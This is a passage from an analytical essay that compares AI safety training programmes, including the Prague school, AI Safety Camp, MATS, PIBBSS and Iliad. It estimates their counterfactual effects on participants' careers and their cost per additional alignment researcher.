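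They looked up 101 people who had taken part in the fourth to sixth camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before, not counting publications from the camp project itself. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because these people might well have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

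Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Those four are 17% of the people who replied, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for no one else. Holton and Yagudin estimated that the camp was pivotal for 5–10% of participants.

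Holton expected hardly any careers to have really changed and was surprised by how many had. But the estimate depends on guessing what eight people would otherwise have done. Some of them might have found another way into the field, and some of the 13 who were removed might not have.

The assessment also quotes the organisers' list of jobs that participants later got. The list includes two of the founders of ACS, so the camp is part of the history of alignment research in Prague.

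### Why a high success rate may not mean much

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 (roughly 5%) received offers. A programme this selective would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing, so the share of fellows who end up in AI safety doesn't by itself show how much the programme contributed. Suppose that share is 80%. The programme raised it by 10 percentage points if 70% would have entered the field anyway, and by 60 points if only 20% would have.

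Comparing participants before and after a programme doesn't solve this problem. The organisers of an online alignment course in 2022 found that 18 of their 342 students were working on AI safety when they joined and 123 about two years later, an increase of 31 percentage points. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The organisers thought the course had been decisive for most of the other 20, so by that estimate it accounted for at most about 6 of the 31 points.

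In the discussion of Arb's assessment, Kidd similarly attributed much of MATS's impact to helping people become competent researchers sooner, and believed that many of them would have entered the field eventually. Kidd added that many rejected applicants were very capable and some had already done AI safety research.

The obvious test would be to compare fellows with rejected applicants. MATS (2026) published a detailed analysis of its admissions in May 2026, but it covered only whom mentors chose and how well those fellows did, not what happened to the applicants they turned down.

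MATS is well placed to make this comparison. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waiting list. Those at the top of the list were probably very similar to the last people admitted, particularly as applications turned out to be poor predictors of performance. In three earlier cohorts, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. Scores on one coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. If applications predict performance this poorly, the last few places are awarded partly by chance, which makes it fairer to compare the people who just got in with those who just missed out.

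If 60% of those on the waiting list and 80% of the last people admitted went on to work in safety, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two or three cohorts would be enough. A smaller difference would take much longer to find.

Reapplications would complicate the test. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before. A person on the waiting list one year might become a fellow the next, so researchers would have to count people in the group they were first assigned to. Many applicants also seem not to give up on the field after a rejection, which is a reason to doubt that MATS accounts for most of the 80%.

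### What does an additional researcher cost?

A simple formula makes it possible to compare a cheap programme that has a small effect with an expensive one that has a large effect:

cost per additional researcher = C / (p₁ − p₀)

C is the cost per participant, p₁ is the chance that a participant later does alignment research, and p₀ is the chance that the same person would have done so without the programme.

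The grant for the 2025 school came to about $958 per planned participant. If the school raises each participant's chance of becoming a researcher by one percentage point, an additional researcher costs about $96,000. For comparison, Holton and Yagudin estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund pays about $80,000 a year to support a researcher already in the field.

A fellowship that cost $50,000 per person would have to raise the chance by 52 points to match this. Kidd gave a lower figure for MATS, $40,800 for each additional fellow, which reduces the requirement to 43 points. So if 80% of fellows end up in AI safety, no more than 37% of them could have done so without MATS. The result depends heavily on the assumed effect of the school:

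| Effect of the school | Cost per additional researcher at the school | Effect MATS needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | $383,000 | 11 points |
| 0.5 points | $192,000 | 21 points |
| 1 point | $96,000 | 43 points |
| 2 points | $48,000 | 85 points |
| 3 points | $32,000 | Impossible |

If only 80% of fellows work in safety, MATS can't match the school once the school's effect reaches about two percentage points, or two or three of the 120 participants in each edition.

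Nobody could measure effects this small, because detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would require about 25,600 people in each group, or more than 200 schools' worth of participants. The school could therefore be excellent value for money or have no effect on careers, and nobody could tell which. A large effect at MATS would be much easier to confirm.

The camp looks cheap by the same formula. Holton and Yagudin calculated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, based on a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants and a success rate of 5–10%. They considered $12,000 to $30,000 most plausible. The online course cost £440 per student, so if it was decisive for all 20 people, each additional researcher cost about £7,500. It would be wrong to assume that the school has as large an effect, because it lasts only four days, while camp participants do research for weeks and the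 online course also ran longer.

Kidd's figure also needs some adjustment. It is the cost of adding one more fellow to an existing programme, which is usually lower than the average cost because the staff and offices are already paid for. The terms have become more generous as well, and for winter 2027 MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. A fellow who used the whole computing budget would spend more than $40,000 on computing in 12 weeks.

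The $40,800 figure almost certainly excludes the extension. At the rates MATS advertised for autumn 2026, six months of extension cost about $46,000 in stipends alone. If 80% of fellows took the six months, the cost would rise to nearly $78,000 per fellow, and MATS would need an effect of 81 points to match a one-point effect at the school. That comparison seems too harsh on MATS, because fellows in the extension are already doing alignment research, and much of the money pays for work that a funder might have wanted to support anyway.

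### What the formula omits

The formula ignores people who would have entered the field anyway but start earlier because of the programme. To include them, we can count additional years of research instead of additional researchers. Suppose an additional researcher stays for ten years. If MATS adds 10 points to the chance of entering the field and also saves a year for the 70% who would have entered anyway, it produces 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7 additional years per fellow, at a cost of $24,000 per additional year. A school with a one-point effect and no effect on speed produces 0.1 years per participant, at about $9,600 per additional year. The school is still cheaper in this example, but if its effect were half a point, the two costs would be much closer.

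The comparison also leaves out the value of participants' time. If a working day is worth $300, four days in Prague cost each participant $1,200, which is more than the grant. Twelve weeks in a fellowship cost $18,000, but a stipend of $5,000 a month covers about $14,000 of this. Adding the unpaid time more than doubles the cost of the school but raises the cost of MATS by only about a tenth. MATS would then need an effect of about 21 points, rather than 43, to match one point at the school. Including travel would probably lower that figure further, since MATS pays for travel and many participants in Prague may have to pay for their own.

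The value of mentors' time is harder to estimate. Kidd thought that a lack of training and mentorship held the field back more than a lack of money, and mentoring fellows leaves mentors less time for their own research. But of the ten mentors who answered a survey after the first PIBBSS fellowship, eight thought it had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, including six who thought it had been better. A lecturer in Prague gives up less time and reaches over a hundred people, but probably gets less help with their own research.

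The formula's most important omission is the quality of the research. It counts someone who writes one forgettable blog post the same as someone who founds a research organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS. If a few such cases account for most of a programme's value, the average effect on careers is a poor measure of that value. A summer school could also have a participant like this, but a mentor who works with someone for months has many more chances to influence what they do.

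The formula also does not account for what people work on. Three alumni in MATS's 2024 survey described their work as AI capabilities, meaning they help make AI systems more powerful. Two of them were on the Anthropic team that does the initial training of its models. People disagree about whether such work reduces or increases risk, and someone who thinks it increases risk would need to subtract these people instead of adding them.

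### Do schools feed fellowships?

Some people do follow the path that supporters of short courses often describe, from a course to a fellowship and then a job. One person in the discussion of Arb's assessment had left a job, spent four months on a camp project while taking an online course, attended MATS twice and then received a grant for independent research. But the person who answered for the camp disliked the idea of a pipeline because people's careers are much messier than that. Some participants come back to lead a project, and some leaders return as participants.

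A count of 647 alumni and current fellows from nine fellowships suggests that most people don't follow such a path. Only 12% had done another fellowship before, and about 11% did one afterwards. Of the 218 from MATS, 15% had done another one before. Nine people had gone directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS, either way. The count could easily miss a four-day school, because many people wouldn't list one on their profile.

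MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines whether applicants' experience with AI safety predicts whether mentors rank them. Applicants ticked the kinds of involvement they had had, such as a course or a research programme. The analysis paired applicants ranked by at least one group of mentors with applicants ranked by none. The ranked applicant had ticked more kinds in about 52.5% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

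This is evidence against the idea that taking more courses gets people into fellowships, but it doesn't rule out that one good course helps. Someone who had done one serious research programme scored the same on this measure as someone who had attended one weekend event. A fault in the application form also made the data on which courses people had taken unreliable. The analysis covers only people who applied, so it would miss the school's effect in leading people to apply who would otherwise never have heard of MATS.

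Another result from the same analysis is more encouraging for the school. MATS asked applicants to rank different risks from AI and scored their answers against a reference ranking. Mentors ranked 15% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth on this question, compared with 4% of those in the bottom fifth. A few days of lectures on the arguments for AI risk could plausibly improve someone's answer. It is less clear that this would improve their chances of being ranked, because people who score well may also be better researchers in other ways.

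The one clear case of a taught course designed to lead into a fellowship comes from Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. Iliad runs a course called the Intensive and a three-month mentored fellowship, and it told applicants that doing very well in the course could lead to a place in the fellowship. This makes sense for the organisers, who can watch people solve problems for several weeks before choosing fellows. The Prague school has no comparable fellowship of its own.

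In 2022, the PIBBSS fellows held their retreat next to the school a few weeks before their fellowship ended, so any who attended the school were already doing alignment research. They could present unfinished work to people outside their group, and other participants could learn from them what a fellowship was like. A count of people who went from the school to a fellowship would not measure this.

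### Which format suits whom?

| Format | Length | People per round | Main activity | Funder's cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague school | 4 days | 120–150 planned since 2022 | Lectures and discussions | About $730–1,230 |
| AI Safety Camp | Several weeks, part-time | About 100 | Team projects | About $600–3,000 |
| Iliad Intensive | 3–4 weeks | 16 in April 2026 | Lectures, exercises and coding | At least $5,000 |
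| PIBBSS | About 3 months | About 20 | Research with a mentor | At least $9,000 in stipends |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, usually with an extension | About 120 | Research with a mentor | About $40,800 before the extension |

The school is best suited to people who don't yet know what they want to work on. A mathematician can hear about agent foundations, interpretability and AI governance in the same week and find out which is interesting. A fellow has to choose a mentor and a project much earlier, and may learn little about anything else. MATS advises people who mainly want structured coursework to reconsider applying.

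Someone who wants to understand the theory properly would probably learn more at the Intensive. Iliad describes 130 hours of learning over four weeks, or about six and a half hours a day, compared with about 15 hours of talks at the first school in Prague. The April 2026 course included a day each on idealised agents such as AIXI, agent foundations and learning rewards. Students did mathematical exercises alone and in pairs, and seemed to like the mix of activities. That course took a whole month, but Iliad's *Announcing*, a notice about its later programmes in 2026, advertised a three-week version that emphasised broad coverage of the field, which brings it a little closer to the school.

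A fellowship suits people who already know roughly what they want to do and need to learn how to do it well. Lectures can teach someone what relative reachability is, but they rarely show how a researcher notices that an idea is failing or decides which experiment to run first. A mentor can point these things out as they happen. In the first PIBBSS cohort, fellows with little research experience found the programme harder and needed more structure, and the organisers became less willing to accept people without graduate-level experience.

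A fellowship also gives people a mentor who, after three months of working with them, can write a detailed reference for employers. In the 2026 admissions data, references from AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that very selective hiring was keeping promising people out of the field, and that AI was making this worse by raising the standard that human work has to meet. It recommended, among other things, that programmes use standardised evaluations by mentors.

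People who can't leave a job or a doctorate for three months have fewer choices. The school takes less than a week, and the camp's part-time online format lets people try research alongside their work. The camp also used to be much easier to get into. One former participant remembered that it accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018, and said its main benefit was encouragement to take their own ideas seriously. They thought this encouragement probably worked far better in person and guessed that about a quarter of their group had needed it.

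Even a fellowship has to teach the basics. PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group on AI risk for its first fellows before they started, and the organisers still thought some of them knew too little about machine learning. A good lecture course could cover part of this more cheaply, teaching over a hundred people at once instead of 20. Mentors could then spend more of their time on research.
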